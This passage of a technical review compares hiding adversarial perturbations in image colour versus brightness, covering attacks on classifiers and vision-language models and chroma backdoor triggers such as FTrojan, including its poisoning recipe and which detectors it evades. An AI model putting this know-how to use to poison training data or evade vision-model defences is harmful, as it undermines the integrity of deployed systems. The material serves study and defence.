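In their 2023 follow-up, Aydin and Temizel kept all 1,000 NIPS images and made every attack targeted. They compared shifts of Cb and Cr with shifts of a\* and b\*, the two colour channels of CIELAB (L\*a\*b\*). Fixing L\*, the lightness channel, holds luminance constant rather than luma.

| Channels shifted | Unrestricted, κ = 0 | Unrestricted, κ = 10 | Subpixel, κ = 0 | Subpixel, κ = 10 |
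|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Cb and Cr | 95.0% | 83.8% | 86.1% | 47.0% |
| a\* and b\* | 95.7% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 53.2% |

*Targeted success rates against Inception-v3, from Aydin and Temizel.*

The 95.0% success rate for Cb and Cr shows that the earlier result did not depend heavily on leaving out weakly coloured pictures. About 3.2% of the images were completely grey, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the failures. Most of the other failures were images with a single dominant colour or little local variation.

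Subpixel shifts did much worse when the attacker wanted a confident wrong answer. Aydin and Temizel think this is because most of the pictures were already JPEGs, so subsampling and quantisation had left neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and a shift changed each pixel only slightly. They explain CIELAB's slight advantage over YCbCr the same way, although the two had almost the same success rate on colourful pictures.

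The chroma attacks had far better similarity scores than the RGB attack. At κ = 10, the average LPIPS was 0.019 for unrestricted shifts of Cb and Cr, 0.022 for a\* and b\*, and 0.327 for RGB. But Aydin and Temizel ran the RGB attack without its smoothness term, which normally makes neighbouring arrows point in similar directions. Removing that term probably explains much of the gap, since the full stAdv attack scored 0.021 in the 2021 paper, though it may have had a lower confidence target there. The follow-up did not include a viewer study.

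The shifts sometimes left visible marks where red met grey, because the borrowed colour could not be displayed at the pixel's luma. For example, if a light grey pixel of 180, 180, 180 takes all its chroma from the bicycle frame, its red value should be 306. The program clips it to 255, which lowers the pixel's luma from 180 to about 165. This leaves a dark spot, which people see more easily than a change in colour alone.

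### Large RGB changes with a small colour difference

An attacker can let every channel change, including luma, and penalise the changes that people are likely to see. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) does this with CIEDE2000, a formula for the perceived difference between two colours. In its example, a bright green patch (RGB 15, 240, 15), random noise of up to 15 levels is visible when added to the green channel but not when added to the blue. The noise changes luma by up to about 9 levels in green and by less than 2 in blue.

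The first method takes Carlini and Wagner's attack, which balances success against the size of the RGB change, and replaces the RGB distance with the CIEDE2000 colour difference. Finding the right balance for each picture is slow, so the second method alternates between two kinds of step. While the model classifies the picture correctly, the program changes the picture to raise the model's error. Once the model misclassifies it, the program reduces the colour difference until the attack stops working, then goes back to raising the error. It rounds the picture to 8-bit values at every step and keeps the successful version with the smallest colour difference.

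In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, the alternating method and Carlini and Wagner's attack both fooled the model on all 1,000 NIPS images. The largest change to any RGB value averaged 17.0 levels with the alternating method and 8.5 with Carlini and Wagner's, but the alternating method's total colour difference was half as large, at 57 compared with 114. Over a 299-by-299 image, these totals correspond to typical differences of about 0.2 and 0.4 per pixel.

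Both values are well below 1, which is roughly the smallest difference people notice, so the improvement may be hard to see in these cases. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit can be slight when perturbations are small.

The benefit should be greater when the attacker wants a confident wrong answer. At κ = 40, the average difference per pixel was about 0.4 with the alternating method, 0.8 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.9 with a repeated version of FGSM. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes differences between 1 and 2 as visible on close examination. A few badly altered pixels could still stand out even when the average is low. Zhao and colleagues showed example pictures but did not test them on viewers.

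The researchers report that the method works best in smooth areas of vivid colour and poorly in those of weak colour, such as an overcast sky. The altered pictures withstood JPEG compression better than those from comparable attacks, but few fooled other models. At κ = 40, examples made for Inception-v3 fooled VGG-16 7.2% of the time at best and ResNet-152 only 2.5%. An attacker would therefore need access to the target model or a close copy.

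*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) describes an alternative that needs less computation. It builds the perturbation directly in CIELAB and measures colour difference as Euclidean distance in that space. It also limits how much smooth areas change, because noise is easiest to see there.

### Recolouring whole regions

Recolouring attacks make broader changes and rely on the result looking plausible. Four well-known ones, roughly from most to least visible, are:

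- **Hue shift** (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) changes the hue and saturation of the whole picture. A red bicycle may turn green, which a viewer can notice without seeing the original.
- **cAdv** (Bhattad and colleagues, 2020) groups pixels by colour in CIELAB and recolours some of the groups. The result can look natural alone but different beside the original.
- **ColorFool** (Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) first identifies regions where people expect particular colours, such as skin and sky, and treats them more carefully. Other objects can change colour dramatically.
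- **ReColorAdv** (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) learns one rule for changing colours and applies it to every pixel. Pixels that matched before still match afterwards, and a limit on how far each colour can move keeps the change subtle.

This order is based on how the methods work, not on a viewer test comparing all four. Not all of them keep luma constant. For example, turning pure yellow into pure blue changes only the hue in the HSV colour space, but it lowers luma from 226 to 29.

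Zhao and colleagues consider global colour shifts weaker because applying one rule to every pixel gives the attacker fewer options than changing each pixel separately. But broad changes are harder to remove. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites claims that colour and texture manipulations generally withstand JPEG compression and adversarial training.

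In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) have a language model suggest changes to a photograph's background, weather, or materials and colours, and an AI image editor makes them. The attacker sees only the classifier's scores and can query it at most 100 times per picture. The method succeeded more often than four earlier methods on all eight classifiers tested, including the vision transformers Swin and DeiT. Because it can change colour and background together, the result does not show how well colour changes would work alone.

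### Evidence from newer models

Searches of recent preprints found no tests from 2025 or 2026 of chroma-only perturbations on vision transformers or on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text. The closest evidence comes from attacks that change both colour and brightness.

In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one such attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and supplies the image encoder for many vision-language models. They adjusted separate curves for red, green and blue across the whole picture, much as a photo editor does, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.9% to 2.2%. The method resembles the colour filter in *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson). However, separate RGB curves can change luma, and Nie, Zhang and colleagues set no limit that would guarantee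 an invisible result.

Nie and colleagues also found that an attack on CLIP confined to coarse patterns needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as one using finer patterns at 2/255, and the coarse attack left visible waves. If CLIP is also more sensitive to finer patterns in chroma, the colour patterns that affect it most are the ones that JPEG and resizing are most likely to remove.

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, altered fine detail in full RGB pictures and asked Qwen2-VL-7B to rate from 0 to 10 how real each picture looked. At each of five steps, they tried up to 20 candidate changes and kept the one that moved the rating furthest in the intended direction. The effect was usually modest. The average rating of real Flickr30k photographs fell from 9.1 to 8.4, and the share of real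 COCO photographs judged real barely changed, from 91.6% to 91.0%. On the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, that share fell from 89.0% to 71.5%. The pattern used for this test was so fine that chroma subsampling would remove most of it from the colour channels.

An attacker with access to the image encoder can do much more. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four small open models by changing RGB values until the encoder's output moved away from that of the original picture. Another language model judged that the description had changed in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases. Making the model describe a particular unrelated picture was much harder, with success rates from 1.6% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 47.1% for Granite-Vision.

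Zini and colleagues call these changes imperceptible, but they did not test viewers, and their budgets ranged from about 13 to 51 levels per RGB value. They also don't report how often random noise of the same size changed the description. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) covers targeted attacks on vision-language models with budgets of 4/255 or less. With luma fixed, a budget of 4 levels would allow Cb to change by at most 2.3 levels and Cr by at most 2.9.

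Visible but ordinary changes can also mislead these models. In *When Lighting Deceives* (2025), simulated lighting chosen to cause errors lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on questions about pictures from 68% to 48%, and BLIP-2's from 54% to 33%. Random lighting lowered LLaVA-1.5's score to 59%, almost half as large a drop.

A chroma-only attack on a vision-language model would be straightforward to build. An attacker could take Zini and colleagues' method, add the colour conversion in front of the encoder and update only Cb and Cr. The attack would probably have some effect, unless the encoder responded only to luma. No one has tested how large the change would have to be or whether people would notice it.

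## Whether luma or chroma is the better place for a perturbation

Whether luma or chroma is the better place for a perturbation depends on how strongly the model responds to a change in each and how easily people see that change. Models usually respond more to luma, but people also notice luma changes more easily. Most published comparisons measure the model's response carefully but barely measure visibility.

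### Effect per unit of visibility

Suppose a small change of d levels in one channel raises a model's error by gd, where g is the model's gradient for that channel. Suppose also that the change has a visibility of wd², where the weight w is larger for channels in which people notice changes more easily. An attacker who can afford a total visibility of V can then make a change of at most √(V/w), which gives

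effect = g√(V/w), or effect² = V · g²/w

The better channel for a perturbation is the one with the larger g²/w, where g is how strongly the model responds to the channel and w is the channel's visibility weight. If the model responds twice as strongly to luma as to chroma, luma is the better choice as long as its visibility weight is less than four times chroma's.

In an example with invented numbers, the luma gradient is 3, the chroma gradient is 1, the chroma weight is 1 and the attacker's visibility limit is 1.

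| Luma weight | g²/w for luma | g²/w for chroma | Effect of luma alone | Effect of chroma alone | Best effect using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Chroma is the worse place for a perturbation when luma has a weight of 4, equally good at 9, and better at 16. If the visibilities of the two changes add up, the best perturbation always uses both channels and divides the visibility between them in proportion to g²/w. Even at a luma weight of 16, an attacker who changes only chroma gives up a fifth of the possible effect.

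Experiments with viewers can supply realistic weights. Watson, Yang and colleagues (1997), in *Visibility of Wavelet Quantization Noise*, added noise to the Y, Cb or Cr channel of a plain grey image. Viewers saw two intervals of about a quarter of a second each and had to pick the one with the noise. The threshold was the noise strength at which they were right 82% of the time. At 8 cycles per degree, the fitted thresholds were about 3 levels in luma, 7 in Cr and 12.5 in Cb.

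If w is one divided by the square of the threshold, luma has about 5.5 times the weight of Cr and 17 times the weight of Cb. Luma is then a better place for the perturbation than Cr only if its gradient is more than 2.3 times as large, and better than Cb only if its gradient is more than 4.1 times as large. These figures are rough because only three people took part and the plain grey background did nothing to hide the changes. A change in Cr also alters the screen's light output slightly, which may have helped the viewers detect it.

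### How much of an ordinary attack ends up in luma

Most of the attacks that Pestana and colleagues ran changed luma about 1.5 times as much as Cb or Cr, averaged over 5,000 photographs. They reasoned that luma carries more of the shape and texture that classifiers use, so an efficient attack should concentrate on luma.

Part of the difference comes from the colour conversion. Independent random noise of equal strength in red, green and blue would change luma about 7% more than Cb and 2% more than Cr. The observed gap is much larger, so the attacks must have tended to move the three RGB values in the same direction. A correlation of about 0.3 between each pair of channels would be enough to produce that gap.

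The measurements have problems, however. For the network DenseNet-121, quadrupling the FGSM budget from 0.01 to 0.04 roughly quadrupled the distance in each RGB channel. The luma distance should have quadrupled too, because the conversion is linear, but it rose by only 27%, from 6.40 to 8.10. Something else, perhaps rounding or a different way of scaling, must have affected the YCbCr figures. For DDN, an attack that looks for the smallest Euclidean change, the paper lists identical distances for three different networks at 20 iterations, which is more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence. The direction of the result is probably right, but the factor of 1.5 is uncertain.

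Even if we take the factor at face value, a rough calculation suggests that a perturbation in chroma, especially Cb, would affect the model more than an equally visible one in luma. If the model's gradients for red, green and blue are equally large and have that correlation of 0.3, its luma gradient is about 1.3 times its Cb gradient and 1.6 times its Cr gradient. Both ratios are below the break-even values from the viewing experiment, which are 4.1 for Cb and 2.3 for Cr.

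### Attacks confined to luma

Pestana and colleagues then tested attacks that keep only the luma part of the perturbation. At each step, the program computes an ordinary perturbation, then combines the new luma with the original picture's Cb and Cr. The luma-only versions succeeded more often at the same budget.

| Network | FGSM, all channels | FGSM, luma only | PGD, all channels | PGD, luma only |
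|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 77.5% | 88.3% | 69.5% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.5% | 81.6% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.0% | 83.4% | 68.7% | 80.4% |

*Success rates at a budget of 0.002, from Pestana and colleagues.*

A perfect search over all channels could never do worse than a luma-only search with the same RGB budget, because it includes every perturbation available to the luma-only search. The gap therefore shows that the all-channel attacks searched less well.

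Ordinary FGSM takes one step, but the luma-only version takes many steps of 0.0001 each. PGD also takes many small steps and normally beats FGSM, yet here its all-channel version did worse than FGSM on every network and at every budget. Elsewhere in the paper, PGD with a budget of 0.01 fools the three networks on 99% to 100% of the correctly classified photographs in the same set. In the comparison with luma-only attacks, its success rate at that budget is only 90.6% to 94.1%. A properly tuned PGD might have closed the gap with the luma-only attacks.

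The experiment also had no chroma-only attack, so we can't use it to rank luma against chroma. The team did not ask viewers which pictures looked more altered. A budget of 0.002 is about half of one level on the 0-to-255 scale, so an ordinary 8-bit file could not have stored these perturbations accurately.

### Changing the balance between luma and chroma

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023) come closer to a direct comparison in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*. They made perturbations with one network and tested them on others, as an attacker without access to the target model would have to. At each step, they converted the perturbation to YCbCr, applied a DCT and kept only a third of all coefficients. They varied the share of luma coefficients kept from none to all, and split the rest of that third equally between Cb and Cr.

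Fooling rates rose steadily with luma's share of the allowance. Giving more to Cb or Cr lowered them by about the same amount. The team chose to keep 90% of the luma coefficients and 5% of each chroma channel's as a compromise between fooling rate and visibility, but did not test visibility with viewers.

This is better evidence that luma perturbations transfer well between models, but the comparison is still biased towards luma. Each share is a fraction of the number of coefficients, regardless of their size. If an ordinary attack puts more of its strength into luma, keeping a luma coefficient usually preserves more of the perturbation than keeping a chroma one. The program also starts each step from an attack on all three RGB channels, so even when no luma coefficients are allowed, it keeps the chroma part of that attack and never searches for the best chroma change.

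Perturbations limited to fine detail also worked poorly. When Wu and colleagues kept only the high-frequency coefficients, most fooling rates fell to zero. That would weaken the case for chroma, because people see fine colour patterns least well. However, the paper describes applying the DCT to the whole image before cutting the result into blocks, so it is unclear exactly which patterns the high-frequency setting kept.

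### Shrinking the colour noise

*Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, by Bilgin Aksoy and Alptekin Temizel, addresses the snow-like coloured speckle that ordinary attacks leave. The method converts the noise to YUV and multiplies the U and V parts by a factor α between 0 and 1. It also fades all the noise towards the edges of the picture, on the assumption that the main object is near the centre. It then adjusts the attack's strength to find the smallest change that still fools the model.

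Three attacks were tested on three networks, using 1,000 images. Choosing the best α in each case reduced the Euclidean distance from the original image by 5.9% to 41.3%, and by 22% on average.

| Attack and network | Ordinary attack | Fading only (α = 1) | Best α | No colour noise (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ResNet-50 | 40.78 | 30.19 | 23.95 (α = 0.2) | 25.87 |
| FGSM, Inception-v3 | 4.30 | 3.36 | 3.36 (α = 1) | 6.36 |
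| Carlini and Wagner, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.328 (α = 0.6) | 0.343 |
| MIM, Inception-v3 | 0.601 | 0.593 | 0.459 (α = 0.2) | 0.464 |

*Average Euclidean distance needed to fool the model, from Aksoy and Temizel. MIM is a version of FGSM that takes repeated steps and builds up momentum.*

Fading alone produced well over half of the improvement for FGSM on ResNet-50, but almost none of it for MIM on Inception-v3. Shrinking the colour noise cut the distance by more than a fifth for MIM on Inception-v3, but made the result worse for FGSM on the same network. Removing all the colour noise was not the best choice for any attack or network, which fits the earlier calculation that the best perturbation uses both luma and chroma.

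Euclidean distance in RGB measures visibility poorly, though. It gives luma and chroma changes nearly equal weight, which favours the channel with the stronger gradient. The attack must also add luma noise to make up for the colour noise it loses. Under the weights from Watson and colleagues, a picture could move closer to the original in RGB distance and still look more altered. Aksoy and Temizel report that their pictures look better, and the samples they print have less colour noise, but they did not run a viewing test.

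### When colour noise looked worse

In *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, Yaoshiang Ho and Samuel Wookey expected chroma to be the better place to hide a perturbation but concluded that luma was better. They first tried the luma-free FGSM attack described earlier, which rarely fooled a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

They then tried a shortcut, changing only those pixels where the attack would raise at least one RGB value and lower another. This produced adversarial examples, but with a "rainbow snow" texture that they found more visible than the result of plain FGSM. They ultimately recommended instead changing a pixel only if the attack would move red, green and blue in the same direction, and only in busy parts of the picture. This looked better than plain FGSM on some pictures and worse on others, particularly those with few busy areas.

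The shortcut does not hold luma constant. In the earlier example, where a pixel's red and green rise by 8 and its blue falls by 8, luma changes by more than three-quarters as much as it would if all three rose by 8. The snow was therefore partly brightness noise. Leaving out the other pixels also weakens the attack, so the remaining pixels may have needed larger changes to fool the model.

There is little evidence on visibility. Ho and Wookey used 100 images, each 32 pixels square, and judged the results themselves. Most of the plain FGSM images already looked identical to the originals, so the comparison depends on the few that looked different.

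The luma-free attack probably failed because removing luma weakened the perturbation, rather than because the colour conversion acts as a "hash function", as the paper suggests. If the model's red, green and blue gradients are equally large and independent in direction, a single FGSM step loses a third of its effect. With the correlation of 0.3 estimated earlier, it loses about half. Roughly doubling the remaining chroma change should restore the effect, at least while the changes are small. The paper doesn't report the step size or whether a larger step would have worked.

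### How chroma attacks can still succeed

These results are compatible with the success of the chroma-shift attack, which moves existing colours within the image and leaves luma unchanged. Temizel worked on both that attack and the method for shrinking colour noise. In the chroma-shift paper, Aydin and colleagues accept that luma contains most of what they call "adversarial energy" but conclude that chroma contains enough to fool a classifier.

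The visibility of a colour change depends heavily on how the attacker makes it. Added noise can put a green speck on a grey wall where nothing else is green, whereas moving the existing colour changes only places where the colour already varies. Moving colour therefore probably lowers the visibility weight in the earlier formula, so the attacker can make a larger change for the same visibility.

The visibility of noise also depends on how much the image is enlarged. Without enlargement, a CIFAR-10 picture is less than a centimetre wide on the desktop monitor described earlier, so people normally enlarge it. Noise that alternates from pixel to pixel has a frequency of 19 cycles per degree without enlargement and 2.4 when each pixel is eight times as wide. On the fitted curves from Watson and colleagues, that lowers the threshold for Cb noise from about 37 levels to 4. Colour noise that is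 invisible in a photograph at normal size could therefore be obvious in an enlarged thumbnail.

However, enlargement alone doesn't make chroma the worse choice. The luma threshold falls by a similar proportion, from about 10 levels to 1, so Cb noise remains roughly four times harder to detect. If the rainbow snow really was more visible than plain FGSM, the likelier causes are the leftover luma changes and the larger steps. The two judges may also have found coloured specks more objectionable than grey ones even where both were easy to see, which detection thresholds don't measure.

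Whether luma or chroma is better for added noise remains open, because none of these studies ran a fair test. Such a test would apply the same multi-step attack to luma, to chroma and to both, increasing the strength of each until all three fooled the model equally often. Viewers would then compare the pictures at several sizes. For attacks that move colour instead, the results of the chroma-shift viewing test support leaving luma alone.

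### How much current models depend on colour

A chroma attack would not work on a model that ignored colour. Researchers often test how much a model depends on colour by converting pictures to greyscale and measuring the drop in accuracy. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with twelve networks and twenty people. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 broad categories, such as airplane or knife. For comparison, the team also cut pictures into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape but keeps the colours.

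| Viewer or model | Greyscale | Shuffled pieces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 98.4% | 75.8% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 97.7% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4% | 27.6% |
| MobileNetV3 | 85.9% | 21.7% |

*Share of normal accuracy that remained, from Burgert and colleagues.*

All the models relied on colour more than people did, but most relied on it only slightly. Shape mattered far more. Luma carries most of an object's outline, so this supports the view that models respond more strongly to luma on average. The test probably understates the role of colour, because the team mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Aydin and colleagues found larger losses when they converted images to greyscale. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.7% to 86.3%,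 and Inception-v3's accuracy on the 2017 competition images, which cover 1,000 narrower categories, fell from 92.6% to 79.5%.

How much a network relies on colour also depends on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical images and found that removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the datasets, which included skin lesions and stained tissue. Networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures also lost noticeable accuracy. A hidden chroma change may therefore affect a skin-lesion classifier more than one that recognises airplanes. But removing all colour is very different from making a small, carefully chosen change to it, so a model that loses little accuracy in these tests isn't necessarily safe from chroma perturbations.

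Vision-language models can be sensitive to colour even when it is irrelevant to the question. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) made nine recoloured versions of each of 493 pictures by rotating the hues of the whole picture, the relevant object or the largest unrelated area. They counted a model as robust on a picture only if it answered a question correctly for the original and all nine versions. The best of 32 models, InternVL2.5-78B, was robust on 86.2% of the pictures, while GPT-4o was robust on 46.2%, or 69.9% when told to reason step by step.

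Some of those failures would have happened without any recolouring, because a model also fails if it gets the original image wrong. Rotating hues can also change luma considerably. The recolouring was plainly visible, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's models respond to a hidden chroma change.

Colour can also alter how a model interprets text in an image. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), four open models rated the sentiment of 100 short sentences that mixed positive and negative words. On a scale from −1 to 1, printing the positive words in green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average rating by up to 0.42 compared with all-black text, and printing the negative words in red lowered it by up to 0.48. These are the largest shifts among 36 colour settings, so chance may have inflated them slightly. For one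 version of LLaVA, the total range was only 0.04. The coloured words were lighter than the black ones, so luma changed along with chroma.

The wide spread between models suggests that training strongly influences colour sensitivity. The robot trials in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* also suggest this. Success under a spotlight attack ranged from 45.0% to 88.8%, depending on which visual properties varied in training and by how much. Hue stayed fixed throughout, however, and every version could still tell colours apart. Randomising hue in training may make a model less responsive to hidden chroma changes, but it also risks leaving the model unable to tell a red block from a green one.

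## Backdoor triggers placed in the chroma of training images

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training images can teach the model to respond strongly to colour, so chroma is a more promising place for a backdoor trigger than for an adversarial example, which depends on how the model already responds. The best-known chroma trigger works almost every time on uncompressed images, but its pattern is so fine that compression removes most of it.

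### Teaching a model to respond

Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, distinguish adversarial attacks, which exploit a weakness a trained model already has, from backdoor attacks, which create one during training. An attacker who poisons the training data can strengthen the model's response to a chosen pattern, whereas an attacker at test time has to work with the model's existing response to each channel. Suppose 5% of the training images contain the same faint colour ripple and are labelled "stop sign", whatever they show. The ripple is the only feature these images share, so learning to respond to it is the easiest way for the model to reduce its training error.

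A model that combines evidence from the whole picture can detect a ripple too faint for people to see. A ripple in Cb that covers 32 by 32 pixels and never exceeds 1.9 levels can shift a single DCT coefficient by 30. Random noise of about 2 levels per pixel shifts the same coefficient by only about 2, because most of the noise cancels out. A convolutional network can detect the ripple without computing a DCT, by learning a small filter that matches it and averaging the filter's output over the picture. Ordinary photographs contain very little fine colour detail, so not much else would activate that filter.

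A backdoor is harder to plant when the attacker can't change labels. In *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) explain that a network can classify a correctly labelled image from its ordinary features, without learning the trigger. Attackers get around this by poisoning images that are hard to classify, or by first adding an adversarial perturbation that hides the ordinary features.

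### How FTrojan makes its trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, introduced FTrojan, the best-known trigger confined to chroma. To poison an image, the attacker does the following:

1. Convert the image from RGB to luma and two chroma channels.
2. Divide each chroma channel into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and apply a DCT to each block.
3. Add a fixed amount, called the magnitude, to two coefficients in every block.
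4. Reverse the DCT.
5. Convert the image back to RGB.

The attacker then gives the image the target label. Wang and colleagues did this to 5% of the training images. Apart from rounding and clipping, the trigger is the same pattern of pixel changes each time, so the attacker can calculate it once and add it to any image.

The two coefficients are at positions (15, 15) and (31, 31), which give the number of half-cycles across and down the block. The first pattern repeats about every 4.3 pixels in each direction. The second is almost a one-pixel checkerboard, strongest in the middle of the block and fading towards its edges.

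With an orthonormal DCT, which preserves signal energy, a coefficient of magnitude M produces a ripple M × 2/32 levels high. For larger pictures, the team used a magnitude of 50, which gives ripples of 3.1 levels. Where the peaks of the two patterns nearly coincide, chroma changes by about 5.3 levels and blue by about 9. For small pictures, the team used a magnitude of 30, which gives ripples of 1.9 levels.

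The DCT constants printed in the paper would make the ripples twice as high as an orthonormal DCT would, but the image-quality scores match the orthonormal one. When the team put the trigger in red, green and blue at magnitude 30, the PSNR on small photographs was 45.7 decibels, exactly what an orthonormal DCT should give.

The colour equations in the paper's appendix are also wrong. They are labelled YUV but use the coefficients of YIQ, two of them with the wrong sign. As printed, they would give a grey pixel a strong colour. The software probably used a normal conversion. At magnitude 50, the trigger should give a PSNR of about 38.0 decibels in YUV and 40.4 in YIQ, and the paper reports 37.7, which is closer to the YUV figure. Either format would keep the trigger out of luma, so the mistake mainly affects anyone trying to reproduce the exact colours.

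### How well it works

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.40% | 99.36% | 99.94% | not reported | not reported |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.20% | 96.63% | 99.25% | 40.9 dB | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.12% | 86.05% | 99.97% | 40.9 dB | 0.995 |
| ImageNet, 16 categories | 79.60% | 78.63% | 99.38% | 37.7 dB | 0.727 |
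| PubFig (faces) | 89.50% | 88.62% | 99.83% | 37.7 dB | 0.802 |

*Results for FTrojan's standard settings, from Wang and colleagues.*

The paper reports an average attack success of 98.78% and an average accuracy loss of 0.56 percentage points for the standard settings. However, the success figure is the average over every version tested, including those with triggers placed in luma or RGB. The standard version had a slightly higher average success, 99.67%, and a slightly larger accuracy loss, 0.71 points.

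The low SSIM scores for ImageNet and PubFig do not necessarily mean the trigger is visible, because SSIM on colour channels was also low for the hard-to-see stripes in the grey picture.

The attack also worked when far fewer training images were poisoned. Poisoning 1% was enough for a high success rate on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 0.1% was enough on CIFAR-10. A 224-by-224-pixel image contains 49 blocks. Putting the trigger in only nine of them still succeeded 90.6% of the time on ImageNet and 99.9% on PubFig, but with four blocks the rates fell to 15.5% and 9.6%.

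In the clean-label version, the team used a magnitude of 50 on CIFAR-10 and first applied an adversarial perturbation to the images. The attack succeeded 97.7% of the time. The finer pattern alone succeeded 94.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the coarser one.

### Defences that look for a patch

Most of the defences that Wang and colleagues tried were designed for triggers that occupy a small area, such as a white square in a corner. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends every image to the same label, and flags a backdoor when the score exceeds 2. FTrojan's models scored 1.62 and 1.85. ABS, which looks for individual neurons that control a label, also found no backdoor. Februus removes the region that most influences the model's prediction and replaces it with generated content. Attack success stayed above 72%, while normal accuracy fell to 22% on GTSRB and 11% on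 CIFAR-10.

STRIP blends each incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the model's prediction stays unusually stable. It accepted 98.0% of the triggered traffic signs and 77.4% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images. NAD, which retrains the model with guidance from a copy fine-tuned on clean data, lowered attack success by less than half a percentage point.

These results show an advantage to spreading a trigger over the whole picture, but they do not show an advantage to putting it in colour, because a brightness pattern spread just as widely might have passed the same tests.

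Smoothing the training images was much more effective. The mildest Gaussian blur reduced attack success to 8.5% on GTSRB and 26.4% on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered accuracy by 6.4 and 17.4 points respectively. BM3D, a more selective noise remover, reduced attack success to below 20% on both datasets and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but a developer who suspected poisoning might well accept a 5-point loss.

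### Does the colour or the fineness hide it?

Wang and colleagues also put the trigger in the red, green and blue channels at the same magnitude.

| Dataset | Success, chroma | Success, RGB | PSNR, chroma | PSNR, RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.25% | 92.05% | 40.9 dB | 45.8 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.97% | 95.99% | 40.9 dB | 45.7 dB |
| ImageNet | 99.38% | 95.46% | 37.7 dB | 40.4 dB |
| PubFig | 99.83% | 99.25% | 37.7 dB | 41.3 dB |

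If the trigger is identical in all three channels, the RGB version changes only luma, so comparing the two versions is close to comparing luma and chroma directly. The chroma trigger was more effective on every dataset. However, converting a chroma change to RGB enlarges it, so the chroma trigger was also stronger. On CIFAR-10, its typical change to an RGB value was about 1.7 times as large as the RGB trigger's. At equal strength, the gap in effectiveness might shrink or disappear.

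The paper concludes that the RGB version looks worse than the chroma version, but in its own results RGB scores better on PSNR on all four datasets, and chroma never scores better on SSIM. On a third measure, which compares a neural network's predictions for the two pictures, RGB does better on two datasets and chroma on the other two. None of these scores can replace a viewer test, which the team did not run.

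The noise thresholds that Watson and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of what viewers would see. On the desktop monitor described earlier, without enlargement, the near-checkerboard repeats at about 18 cycles per degree in each direction. A ripple of 3 levels is well below the thresholds for both luma and Cb at that frequency, so its fineness alone should make it invisible in either. The coarser pattern is near 9 cycles per degree, where the luma threshold is about 3 levels and the chroma thresholds are roughly two to four times as high. A luma ripple of 3 levels might just be visible, while a chroma ripple of the same height should stay hidden.

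Using chroma helps more to hide a trigger when someone enlarges the picture. At eight times magnification, the ripple of 1.9 levels used for small pictures is above the luma threshold of about 1 level but below the Cb threshold of about 4. A reviewer checking enlarged thumbnails could therefore see a brightness trigger and miss a blue-yellow one of the same height.

The model can learn the pattern without colour. MNIST images are greyscale, so the team put the trigger for that dataset in brightness, and it succeeded 99.94% of the time.

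### What survives compression

Chroma subsampling removes FTrojan's finest pattern, the component at (31, 31), most completely. If the survival factors given earlier are applied along both axes, this component keeps about 0.2% of its amplitude under 4:2:0, while the one at (15, 15) keeps about 55%. At magnitude 50, essentially nothing remains of the (31, 31) component, and a ripple of 1.7 levels remains of the (15, 15) component.

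Quantisation then removes the rest on a flat background. The largest coefficient left in any of JPEG's 8-by-8 chroma blocks is about 5, but at quality 90 it would have to be at least 10 to avoid rounding to zero. Even with full-resolution chroma, both patterns would disappear at quality 75. In textured areas, parts of the trigger may survive.

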